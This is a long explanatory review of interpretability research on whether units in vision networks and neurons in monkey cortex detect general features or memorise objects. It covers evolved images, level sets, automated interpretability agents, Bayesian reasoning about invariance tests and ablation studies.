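| Images | "Is there a face in this image?" (yes) | "Faceness" from 1 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| The generator's versions of face photographs | 84% | 3.1 |
| Evolved for face neurons | 19% | 1.6 |
| Evolved for object-preferring neurons | 11% | 1.4 |
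| Photographs of objects and dogs | 5% | 1.2 |

The second row is a control for the generator's style. The generator can't make photorealistic images, but people still recognised the faces it produced, so style alone doesn't explain the low scores for evolved images.

The less direct experiments gave similar results. When people described the images evolved for face neurons in one word, the most common answer was "monkey" (14%), and only 4% of answers were "face". When they chose among five categories that included "face", they picked it 44% of the time, compared with 27% for the other evolved images and 97% for face photographs. When asked to click on the mouth, they agreed less on its location than they did for real faces.

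Bardon and colleagues conclude that the neurons respond to visual features that are common in faces, rather than to faces as a category. They argue that a category neuron should respond only to its category, which is a demanding standard because almost any detector can be fooled. A neuron that adds up evidence from several facial features might fire strongly for an image that has too much of each feature in the wrong arrangement, much as a network's "bell pepper" unit may respond to scattered pieces of pepper. The label "face neuron" also works fairly well for ordinary pictures, since the neurons' firing across natural images had an average correlation of 0.44 with people's faceness ratings.

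Still, the result rules out the simplest version of memorisation, in which these cells store familiar faces and respond only to images that people would consider similar. The search doesn't identify which features drive the cells. The cells are also from monkeys, which might see more of a face in these images than people do. Some of the recordings combined the activity of several neurons, so an evolved image may have driven a mixture of cells.

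Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, searched photographs of real objects, which avoids the oddities of generated images. They recorded from areas of two macaques' brains that respond more strongly to bodies than to other things, and trained a model of each recording site on its responses to 475 pictures of a computer-drawn macaque. They then used each model to predict which of 6,857 objects would excite the site most and least, and showed the monkeys photographs of those objects.

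The predictions correlated with the recorded responses, although the models had learned only from pictures of macaques. The sites therefore seem to respond to some of the same features in bodies and objects. To find those features, the researchers took each object that excited a site and matched it with the most similar macaque picture, comparing only the properties that affected the site's response. They then highlighted what the two pictures had in common. The highlighted parts of the objects often resembled parts of a macaque's body. For example, a lamp with a bent arm might excite a site because the bend looks like an elbow.

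### The landscape around a peak

A level set contains all the images that produce the same activation in a unit, like a contour line on a map. If an image generator has 4,096 inputs, a level set usually has 4,095 dimensions, so every unit is invariant to a vast number of changes. Finding one such change is therefore weak evidence that a unit detects a general feature, but the shape of the whole set can help to distinguish a unit that follows a rule from one that matches a list of templates.

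In the example of the curved bands, we can start at the tyre (fully curved, thickness 4) and look at the images that produce half the maximum activation, again with thicknesses from 0 to 10:

| Distance from the tyre | Curvature unit | Template unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest image at half activation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Farthest one in the same connected piece | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Farthest one anywhere | 6.5 | 3.5 |

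The curvature unit's response forms a long ridge because thickness doesn't affect it. The template unit's response peaks at the tyre and falls equally in every direction, with separate regions of strong response around the cup rim and the clock frame.

Wang and Ponce (2022), in *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes*, measured these distances in an adversarially trained ResNet50, using 60 units from each of six layers. For each unit, they first found a peak image x*, and then searched for images at a chosen activation c by minimising

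|a(x) − c| + β D(x, x*),

where D is a measure of perceptual difference between images. A positive β finds the nearest images at that activation, and a negative β finds the farthest. Searches that started at the peak explored the piece of the level set around it, while searches from random starting points could end up anywhere.

In the next-to-last layer, the farthest image around a peak was on average only 1.77 times as far from it as the nearest. The activation fell at a similar rate in every direction, as it does for the template unit. Searches from random points found images much farther away, which suggests these units have several separate peaks. Units in the middle layers had much longer ridges. For two of those layers, searches from random points reached only about 1.5 to 1.6 times as far as searches from the peak.

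Wang and Ponce describe the deep units as radial basis functions locally but not globally. A radial basis function depends only on the distance from one central point, which is the template formula with k = 1. So a deep unit behaves like a unit with one template near a peak, but looks more like a unit with several over a wider range.

However, this doesn't mean that the deep units have memorised objects, because a rule with many conditions also produces a compact peak. If a unit requires a certain curvature, colour, texture and arrangement of parts, changing any of them will lower its activation, even on an unfamiliar object. A polysemantic unit with several general features can also have several peaks. The distances depend on D, so a peak that looks round under one measure of similarity may look elongated under another. Wang and Ponce also assume that a search can reach every image in a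 connected piece, but if it gets stuck on a winding ridge, that ridge will look like two peaks.

A better test would be to identify what the images that most strongly activate a unit have in common, then show the unit an unfamiliar shape with the same properties.

They also mapped how sites in monkeys' visual cortex responded to two-dimensional sheets of images around the one that drew each site's strongest response. For one site in the inferior temporal cortex, which responded most to a reddish round object, the images that drew 80% of the maximum response formed a loop through nearly every hue. The site also responded to photographs of an orange, a green apple and brown toast. An ordinary colour test could have found this tolerance. More often, the changes among images that drew equal responses had no simple name, perhaps because gaining one feature could offset losing another. Tests of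 fill, colour, size and position probably cover only a small part of what a neuron tolerates.

### Hypotheses in words

An image that surprises the researcher still needs an explanation. Another approach is to have a language model write the explanation first and then test it on new images. Lad and colleagues did this for their digital twins of V1 and V4 neurons, and most of the pictures generated from the descriptions produced extreme responses. They also counted how many neurons reached a stricter threshold, the top or bottom 1% of responses to natural images:

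| Neurons | Feature described | Generated images | Random photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| V4 | Exciting | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4 | Suppressing | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1 | Exciting | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1 | Suppressing | 47.8% | 4.0% |

Because the descriptions were often vague about a feature's position, size and angle, the researchers let a program shift, resize and rotate each picture to get the most extreme response. They did the same with the random photographs, so the adjustments alone can't explain the results.

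The comparison may still make the descriptions look better than they are, because the percentages for generated images count only the best picture for each neuron. The best of ten random photographs would reach the top 1% for about 10% of neurons even without any adjustment, so the figures near zero suggest that each neuron was tested on fewer random photographs than generated images. Even with ten random photographs per neuron, though, the figure would be far below 84%.

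A bigger concern is that all the stages depend on similar photographs. The V4 twin is built on a network trained on ImageNet, the strongest images come from ImageNet, and the language model and image generator were probably trained on many similar pictures. If the twin wrongly predicts that some common photographic property excites the neuron, the language model can describe that property, the generator can draw it, and the twin will predict a strong response. Lad and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest repeating the test with other kinds of images.

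The researchers also tested the generated pictures only on the twins. They kept neurons whose twins predicted responses to new photographs with a correlation above 0.4, which left 84% of the recorded V1 neurons and 52% of the V4 neurons. A twin can meet that threshold and still make large errors, and a search for extreme responses may favour images on which the twin is wrong. Showing the generated pictures to the monkeys would reveal whether the real neurons respond as predicted.

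The language model had instructions to describe, for example, a glossy dark sphere with a bright highlight instead of an eye. This makes the descriptions easier to test, but a description in terms of shape and shading is therefore no evidence that the neuron responds to these features in objects other than eyes. An experimenter could check by drawing glossy black marbles that nobody would mistake for eyes.

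### Agents that choose their own experiments

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, a system that runs experiments on units in an artificial network. MAIA is built on GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, and it writes short programs to test a unit. The programs can find the 15 photographs that activate the unit most strongly, generate new images from text, edit existing ones and measure the unit's activation. For example, MAIA can add antelope horns to a photograph of a horse to find out whether the horns affect the activation. It uses the results to revise its hypothesis and then runs another experiment, whereas Lad and colleagues' language model wrote each description only once.

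The researchers scored descriptions of a unit from MAIA, from human experts who had the same tools, and from MILAN, an older system that uses only the photographs that activate the unit most. For each description, GPT-4 wrote prompts for seven images that should activate the unit and seven that should not. Another copy of GPT-4 then chose, from all 42 prompts, the seven that fitted each description best and the seven that fitted it worst. If a description is good, images from the best-fitting prompts should activate the unit more than images from the worst-fitting ones.

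The researchers tested MAIA on 100 units in each of three networks. Its descriptions did better than MILAN's and were often about as good as those of experts, who described a quarter of the units. MAIA also outperformed MILAN on artificial "neurons" that the researchers had built so that they knew the correct descriptions. They warn that MAIA still needs human guidance, because it tends to look for confirmation of its first hypothesis and to draw conclusions from a few images.

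*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) describes an agent called SAIA, which is intended to correct this. SAIA studies the score that a whole network gives to an object, instead of the activation of a hidden unit. After reaching a conclusion, it has to predict the scores of new images. In one case, it concluded that a network recognised teddy bears by their educational setting, so it generated images of teddy bears in and out of classrooms. Its predictions failed, and the highest-scoring images showed children playing with the bears, so SAIA changed its hypothesis. It can repeat this cycle up to ten times but usually stops after two to four.

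The researchers tested SAIA on 130 models to which they had added a known dependence, such as a bird detector that gives a lower score when the bird isn't on a beach. SAIA's conclusions improved with each round of checking. SAIA also found that the detector YOLOv8 relies partly on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians, and that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers.

Researchers have continued to use MAIA with newer models. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) ran it with GPT-4o and reran it for about 30 neurons because the first run produced no description. *AnyBottle* (2026) used a version that runs 25 rounds of experiments before it has to name the concept.

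### Descriptions that predict well but are wrong

Suppose an agent describes a unit as a clock detector. Whether a test can correct the mistake depends on the images it includes:

| Image | If the unit detects curves | If the unit detects clocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Round clock | Strong | Strong |
| Brick wall | Weak | Weak |
| Square clock | Weak | Strong |
| Plain hoop | Strong | Weak |

MAIA's scoring method mostly uses images like the first two. For the description "intricate masks", the examples include a Venetian mask as a match and a red bus or a field of flowers as non-matches. A unit that detects faces or ornate patterns would probably pass that test. SAIA's test is harder because it keeps the object and removes only the suspected property, as in comparing a round clock with a square one. Showing that a curve is enough without a clock also requires the hoop.

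Even the right prompt may not produce the right image, because a generator asked for a plain hoop may add shading and a background. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) also point out that a text prompt can carry only part of the information about what activates a unit. They do without prompts and draw images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) e^(βa(x)),

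where p(x) is the probability of an image among natural images and β sets how strongly the activation counts. This should give images that look natural and activate the unit. But for the choice between clocks and curves, it has the drawback that a hoop and a clock with equal activations will appear in the same proportions as in natural images. If clocks are a hundred times more common, nearly all the images will show clocks. The decisive images are often unnatural or rare, so a method that stays close to natural images will seldom produce them.

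Some researchers check an agent's description against one that experts have published. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, found several problems with this check when they used it on language models. They built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and had it explain the parts of six mechanisms that other researchers had described. Its explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones, but no better than those of a system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass. Claude had also memorised the published findings for at least one of the mechanisms and could guess others from superficial clues. An agent that calls InceptionV1's unit 3b:379 a curve detector might likewise be recalling the 2020 study.

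The published descriptions weren't always reliable either. Experts had described one component as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but in 150 new examples it attended most to the previous one only 42% of the time. An agent that disagreed with the experts would have lost marks for a description that may have been better than theirs.

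## What passing or failing an invariance test establishes

An experimenter can test whether a unit detects curves or clocks by showing it a square clock or a plain hoop. Repeated tests with a round clock won't help, because both kinds of unit would respond to it. Passing an invariance test is evidence of a general detector, and failing is evidence of memorisation, only to the extent that the other kind of unit would probably have given the opposite result.

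### How far a result shifts the odds

Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. If we write the odds as detector to memoriser, then

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | detector) / P(result | memoriser).

P(result | detector) is the probability of the result if the unit is a general detector. Statisticians call the fraction the likelihood ratio.

Suppose that a detector passes every test and a memoriser passes each of ten independent tests with probability 0.8. The memoriser then passes all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, so ten passes favour the detector by about 9 to 1. But if the ten tests show one shape in ten colours, they aren't independent. Perhaps 80% of memorisers ignore colour and would pass them all, while the other 20% would fail. Ten passes then count for no more than one, and the ratio is 1/0.8. Other invented cases show what else matters:

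| Result | Detector's chance of passing each test | Memoriser's chance | Ratio in favour of the detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten passes, independent tests | 1 | 0.8 | 9.3 |
| Ten passes, one shape in ten colours | 1 | 0.8 for all ten together | 1.25 |
| One pass on a hard test | 1 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Ten passes, imperfect detector | 0.95 | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Nine passes and one failure, imperfect detector | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

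Passing one test that memorisers rarely pass is stronger evidence for a general detector than passing ten that they usually pass. In the last row, one failure cancels most of the evidence from nine passes, because a memoriser is four times as likely as the detector to fail.

The starting odds matter too. A ratio of 9.3 turns even odds into a probability of about 90%. If only one in ten candidate units really is a curve detector, the same ten passes raise the probability that a unit is one to only about 51%.

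Nobody knows these probabilities exactly, but an experimenter can estimate how likely a memorising neuron is to pass by running the test on units known to be specific to one kind of object. AlexNet's output unit for "red wolf" did well on both the curvature fit and the position test, which suggests that object-specific units often pass those two tests.

### What a sample of images covers

If a unit fails on a fraction p of images, it passes on all n images drawn independently at random with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 300, this probability falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. An experimenter who sees no failures in 300 draws can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%.

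The bound applies only to the distribution that the test images came from. If plain hoops make up one in 100,000 photographs, a unit could fail on every hoop and still have a failure rate far below 1%. Sampling more photographs from the same collection would barely help to find this failure, but testing the unit on one image of a plain hoop would reveal it.

Crossing the nuisance factors, as experimenters do with fill and colour, runs into a different limit. Ten factors at five levels each make 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At half a second per image, a monkey would need 56 days without a break to see each one once. A random sample of 300 can still find many failures, depending on how many factors have to coincide to cause one:

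| The unit fails when | Chance that 300 random combinations include a failure |
| --- | --- |
| Two factors have particular levels | Over 99.99% |
| Three factors do | 91% |
| Four factors do | 38% |
| All ten do | 0.003% |

A small random sample therefore tends to reveal simple interactions, such as a unit failing on red outlines, but miss complicated ones. A network can process all 9.8 million images, but the grid only varies the factors its designer thought of. No such grid could include every shape, because there are more than 10⁴⁷ possible closed curves in even a 31 × 31 image.

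### When "no significant difference" counts as a pass

Experimenters often call a unit invariant if a statistical test finds no significant effect of the nuisance factor. In 2019 Nasr and colleagues used this criterion to look for number detectors in a network that had learned to classify photographs. They showed the network images of 1 to 30 objects in three styles, which controlled for properties such as total area and density, with seven images per combination of number and style. A unit qualified if number had a significant effect on its activation (p < 0.01) and neither style nor the interaction between number and style did. Of the 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, 9.6% qualified.

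*On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) repeated the analysis with more images. Only about 2% of units qualified with 20 images per combination, and none did with 80. In an untrained copy of the network, 12.8% of units qualified on the original seven-image test.

They attributed the original result to having far fewer images than units. But the analysis tests each unit separately, and at p < 0.01 only about 1% of units would show a significant effect of number by chance. More likely, seven images are too few to reveal a modest effect of style, so the test classes units that depend on style as invariant.

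The opposite mistake is to fail a nearly invariant unit because, with enough images, even a trivial effect of style becomes significant. Zhang and Wu's results for another network suggest that large samples don't explain every failure. They trained the network to recognise numbers, and about 60% of its units still qualified with 100 images per combination. When the objects varied 50% more in size than in training, however, no units qualified, and the network's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2%. The units had been invariant only over familiar sizes. An experimenter can avoid both mistakes by deciding in advance how large an effect would matter and then testing whether the effect is smaller.

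The dispute has continued. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* again reported that 9.3% of units were selective for number. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, found that such units made up 5.7% of the last convolutional layer in a trained AlexNet and 7.7% in an untrained one. For both networks, a linear classifier using the layer's activity correctly identified which of two images had more dots about 85% of the time.

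The trained and untrained networks gave different results when the number of white dots conflicted with their proportion. For example, an image with 5 white dots out of 10 has more white dots than one with 4 out of 6, but a lower proportion of them. Cho and colleagues trained a classifier to pick the image with the higher proportion. On conflicting pairs, it scored 60.6% with the trained network and 49.9% with the untrained one, where guessing gives 50%. A score of 60.6% is modest, but this test distinguished the two networks, which the unit-level test could not do.

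### Invariance that comes with the architecture

A convolutional channel applies the same weights at every position, so when a shape moves, the channel's activation map moves with it. If an experimenter scores the channel by the highest value in its map, the score will be almost perfectly invariant to position whatever the channel detects, so even a channel that matches only the rim of one particular cup would pass the test.

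Pooling, which replaces neighbouring activations with their maximum or average, gives single units some tolerance to small shifts. Data augmentation adds shifted, flipped or recoloured copies of the training photographs, so a unit that memorises cups will probably still respond to them after those changes. In all of these cases, a unit that has memorised specific objects is about as likely to pass the test as one that detects a general feature, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

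Some invariance appears without training. In *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Cheon, Baek and Paik (2022) gave AlexNet random weights and showed it computer-drawn objects of nine kinds, mostly furniture. On average, 565 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer responded more strongly to toilets than to the other objects. They did so over a wider range of viewpoints than the similarity between the images could explain. Because their weights were random, these units can't have memorised a toilet or learned a rule about toilets. Cheon and colleagues traced the tolerance to chance wiring, in which a unit receives roughly equal input from units that respond most strongly to different views.

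This is consistent with the earlier findings that untrained networks are much less invariant than trained ones, because those findings concern typical units, whereas the toilet units are the 1.3% that met a criterion. Cheon and colleagues classed some of these toilet units as viewpoint-invariant because viewpoint had no significant effect, which is the kind of criterion that caused problems with the number units.

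The images and criterion used probably matter too. Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category-selectivity in ANNs differs systematically from human fMRI responses*, searched 35 models with the images that neuroscientists use to find brain areas selective for faces, scenes, bodies and words. They found robust category-selective units in all the trained models and in none of the untrained ones.

### Units that ignore differences that matter

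A unit that responds to any bright patch can pass invariance tests for texture and position, but its response would also stay the same if a circle were changed to a square. Testing for invariance therefore makes sense only alongside a test of whether the response changes with the property of interest.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, showed how far this problem can go in whole networks. They call a change to an image a nuisance if a reliable judge, such as a person, would still give the image the same label, and semantic if the judge would not. A network G is excessively invariant when a semantic change leaves its output the same:

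G(x*) = G(x), although x* and x deserve different labels.

To find such images, they built a network F that loses no information, so that they could run it backwards. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers. The first 1,000 numbers, z_s, are the scores for ImageNet's categories, and classification ignores the rest, z_n. The researchers took the scores from image A and the remaining numbers from image B, then computed

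x* = F⁻¹(z_s from A, z_n from B).

The resulting pictures looked like image B, but the network gave them exactly the same 1,000 scores as image A. The network classified ImageNet about as well as VGG-19, with an error rate of 29.5% compared with 28.7%. Jacobsen and colleagues also found the same weakness in an ordinary network, ResNet-152, by adjusting one image until its scores approximately matched those of another.

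They attribute it to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence, so a few predictive features can be enough. As a remedy, they train a second classifier to find the category in the unused numbers, and train the network to make that classifier fail.

A network that reduces an image of 150,000 numbers to a thousand scores must give many images the same scores. Surprisingly, these include pictures that people would put in entirely different categories. A single hidden unit discards far more information, so one odd image that activates a curve unit is only weak evidence that the unit doesn't detect curves. Responses to ordinary images without curves would be much stronger evidence.

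Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that networks adversarially trained to withstand small changes to an image were more vulnerable to changes that alter the image's meaning but not the network's output. A unit in such a network may therefore pass more invariance tests partly because it fails to respond to more of the changes that matter.

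### A cue that every stimulus shares

A unit or network can also pass by using a property that the experimenter forgot to vary. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-50 to tell images with a closed outline from images with an open one, with other lines in both as distractions. The network scored 99.95% on new images of the same type, while people scored 88%.

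The researchers then tested the network on 15 variants without further training. It still did well when the outlines were curved, when they had more corners than in training, and when the distracting lines were missing. But its performance fell to almost chance level when the lines changed in width or colour. An experimenter who had tried only seven variants like those it passed might have concluded that it had learned what "closed" means.

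Funke and colleagues next trained a network that could use only patches of 33 by 33 pixels, too small to follow an outline all the way round. It reached nearly 90% accuracy. In the training images, the distracting lines were all fairly long, so a loose end on a short line usually meant an open outline, and the network used this cue.

The small-patch network failed on a variant that hid the cue, but the original network did well, so the original apparently relied on something else. The experiment therefore doesn't identify the original network's method, but it shows that high accuracy on this task doesn't require a general notion of closedness. That makes it more likely that a network without one would pass.

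Funke and colleagues also point out that a system may have the relevant ability and still perform badly on a particular set of images. This network had seen only one line colour during training, so it had no examples showing that colour was irrelevant.

### Failures that don't show memorisation

A stimulus may lie so far from natural images that even a general detector responds weakly, as AlexNet's deeper units did to plain white shapes. A useful control is to draw a familiar object in the same style as the unfamiliar one. Suppose one unit detects curves on any object but needs realistic shading, while another has memorised clocks:

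| Image | General detector that needs shading | Clock memoriser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph of a clock | Strong | Strong |
| Photograph of a croissant | Strong | Weak |
| Outline of a clock | Weak | Strong or weak |
| Outline of a croissant | Weak | Weak |

An experimenter who went straight from the photographed clock to the outlined croissant would see both units fail, and could easily attribute both failures to the unfamiliar shape. Testing the units on a photographed croissant as well would distinguish them. Checking each unit's summed input before the ReLU can also help.

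Other units respond to a combination of properties. Suppose a unit adds 0.6 for a curve and 0.6 for a smooth texture, then subtracts 1. A curve or a smooth texture alone leaves the unit inactive, but both together give 0.2. The unit fails every test with plain curves, yet it responds to smooth curved surfaces on objects of any kind.

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (2024) discusses a similar uncertainty about whether neurons in the parietal cortex represent number. To claim that they do, researchers have to show that the neurons' responses depend on number, don't depend on other things, and stay the same however the number is presented. One experiment found that activity in overlapping parts of the parietal cortex depended on both the value of a numeral and its printed size. That lack of invariance suggests that the neurons represent a mixed quantity,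 perhaps "how much" in general, which is a broader feature than number and not a memory of specific numerals.

A feature can also be spread over several units. Let c be curvature and t the strength of a texture, both between 0 and 1. One unit's activation is 2 + c + t and another's is 2 + c − t. Both fail a test for texture invariance, but their average is 2 + c, which doesn't depend on texture. If later layers use the average, the network has a general curvature feature that no test of single units would find.

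*Local vs distributed representations* (2024) compared single neurons with such combinations in ResNet50, using 560 participants. For each of 80 neurons, the researchers looked for a direction in the layer's activity that recurred in the images that activated the neuron most strongly. Participants recognised what the strongest images had in common more reliably for directions than for single neurons, especially in deep layers. Removing a direction also usually lowered the network's score for the image's category more than removing a neuron did. This second result is less surprising than the first, because a direction can include the activity of many neurons.

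Testing a whole layer can also show how independently it represents different quantities. In all 12 architectures that Cho and colleagues examined, training increased the angle between the directions that carry number and those that carry proportion. When they artificially altered this angle in trained networks, a larger angle barely affected how accurately the two quantities could be read out, but it reduced the damage that removing one did to the other. So a quantity can be easy to read from a layer without being independent of the others.

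### Whether the network uses the unit

Even a perfect curve detector may make no difference to the network's answers. Researchers usually test this by ablation: they fix the unit's output at zero for every image, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and measure how much accuracy falls.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) compared the damage from removing each unit with the unit's class selectivity. Like the selectivity score of Madan and colleagues, class selectivity contrasts a unit's average activation for the category that activates it most with its average for the others. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In networks trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. This negative correlation came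 mostly from the early layers. In an ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing others. The researchers concluded that methods based on highly selective units may be misleading, though they had not measured selectivity for features such as curvature.

They also found that networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, lost accuracy faster as units were removed. This is evidence about memorisation by a whole network, but it doesn't identify which units store the memorised examples.

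Zhou, Sun and colleagues replied in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) that overall accuracy hides the damage caused by removing a unit. In an AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, they removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one of 365 categories lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Removing units with higher class selectivity tended to cause larger losses in the worst-affected category.

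The worst of 365 categories will often look bad by chance, however. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, reduced this problem by choosing the important units on training images and measuring the damage on others. They used a VGG-16 network with 512 units in its last convolutional layer, and tested how well it told ski resorts from all other places:

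| Units removed | Accuracy for "ski resort" (guessing gives 50%) |
| --- | --- |
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 units most important for recognising ski resorts reduced accuracy over all 365 categories by only 0.7 percentage points. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which you would expect to see at a ski resort.

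Other results support Morcos and colleagues. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) reports a correlation of only about −0.22 between selectivity and the change in accuracy for the worst-affected category. Some highly selective units were critical for one category, but many were unimportant. In *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* (2020), removing a selective unit slightly improved performance, while removing unselective ones harmed it. The label "selective" may itself be misleading, since *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) found that the most selective units either missed many examples of their object or responded to many other things.

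Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, added a penalty on class selectivity to the training objective instead of ablating units. On CIFAR-10, they could reduce average selectivity to about a twentieth of its usual level while losing only about 2% in accuracy. For a network trained on a smaller version of ImageNet, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by over 2%. They also checked that the selectivity hadn't moved into combinations of units.

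This is good evidence that networks don't need class-selective units, but weaker evidence about whether ordinary networks rely on the ones they learn. It also concerns categories rather than simple visual features. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Ukita, in which removing strongly orientation-selective units did more harm than removing weakly selective ones. That result is probably more relevant to curve detectors.

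Later work has found more cases in which selective units matter. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, by Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, reports that removing units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words from self-supervised networks caused different recognition problems depending on which group was removed. Dravid and colleagues silenced 2,672 of the 36,864 neurons in a language model, choosing those with close counterparts in another model. Performance dropped much more than when they silenced the same number of other neurons from the same layers.

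When removing a unit does nothing, other units may be carrying the same information. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model in which silencing one grammatical unit had a negligible effect on predictions, but removing the whole direction that carried the same distinction harmed them 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal size. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that a negative ablation result doesn't show that a component is unimportant if the network stores information redundantly.

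A strong activation also does not show that a component supports the network's answer. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) found that, in the late layers of a vision transformer, the most active features differed from those that drove the classification and could count against the correct category.

Ablating a unit gives some evidence about whether it has memorised specific objects, but can't settle the question. Removing a unit that has memorised wheels should mainly impair recognition of vehicles, whereas removing a general circle detector might also impair recognition of clocks and plates. However, later layers could use a general circle detector only for vehicles, in which case removing it would cause the same damage as removing a unit that has memorised wheels.

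### Five principles applied to a curve detector

In November 2026, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, proposed five principles for getting from observations of a network to claims about how it works. A preliminary principle, numbered 0, warns that every result depends on the method of measurement. The right-hand column applies their principles to a unit that somebody claims is a curve detector:

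| Principle | For a supposed curve detector |
| --- | --- |
| 0. Results depend on measurement | Compare drawings with photographs, and activations before and after the ReLU |
| 1. Treat the object of study as a hypothesis | Check whether a group of units or a direction describes the curve feature better than one unit |
| 2. Separate information that is present from information in use | Remove the curve information and see whether later units or the network's answers change |
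| 3. Separate causal relevance from causal role | Find a change for which "curve" and "clock" predict different effects in later layers |
| 4. Separate individual roles from their organisation | Silence the unit, its inputs and its neighbours, separately and together |
| 5. Look for what stays the same, then revisit the first choice | Repeat the tests on new shapes and in networks with other starting weights |

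The second principle applies to any experiment that reads a property out of a layer. Category information is available across much of the human visual system, but only some of it predicts how people categorise what they see. Similarly, recovering curvature from a layer with a classifier doesn't show that the next layer uses curvature.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the third with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song area of the brain disrupts singing at once, but birds recover after permanent damage to the same area. The sudden disruption also affects other circuits, so it doesn't isolate the area's own function. Language models have the opposite problem, because later components partly compensate for a missing one. If accuracy drops when we remove a curve unit, we know the unit matters on those images, but not whether it supplied curvature or something that accompanies curves.

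The evidence cited for the fourth principle is an experiment on mice planning a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced it in both, activity did not recover during the delay before the movement. The two hemispheres were partly redundant, and one could restore the other. The same design would suit InceptionV1's ten curve units. If removing one unit has little effect but removing it together with its neighbours has a large effect, the units are probably partly redundant too.

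The principles alone would not expose a memoriser, because a unit that has memorised wheels can still carry information that the network uses and have a definite place in a circuit. The third principle distinguishes a wheel memoriser from a curve detector only if the experimenter writes down "wheels" as a rival to "curves" and works out where their predictions differ. The fifth can also distinguish them if the new conditions include unfamiliar shapes. Hu and colleagues set no numerical standard for either principle, so the experimenter still has to estimate how often a memoriser would pass.

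By these principles, the evidence for the role and organisation of the curve units in InceptionV1 is unusually strong, because the OpenAI team rebuilt the units from a description of their weights. It is still unclear whether they satisfy the first principle, because sparse autoencoders found features suggesting that the network's representation of curves extends beyond the ten units.
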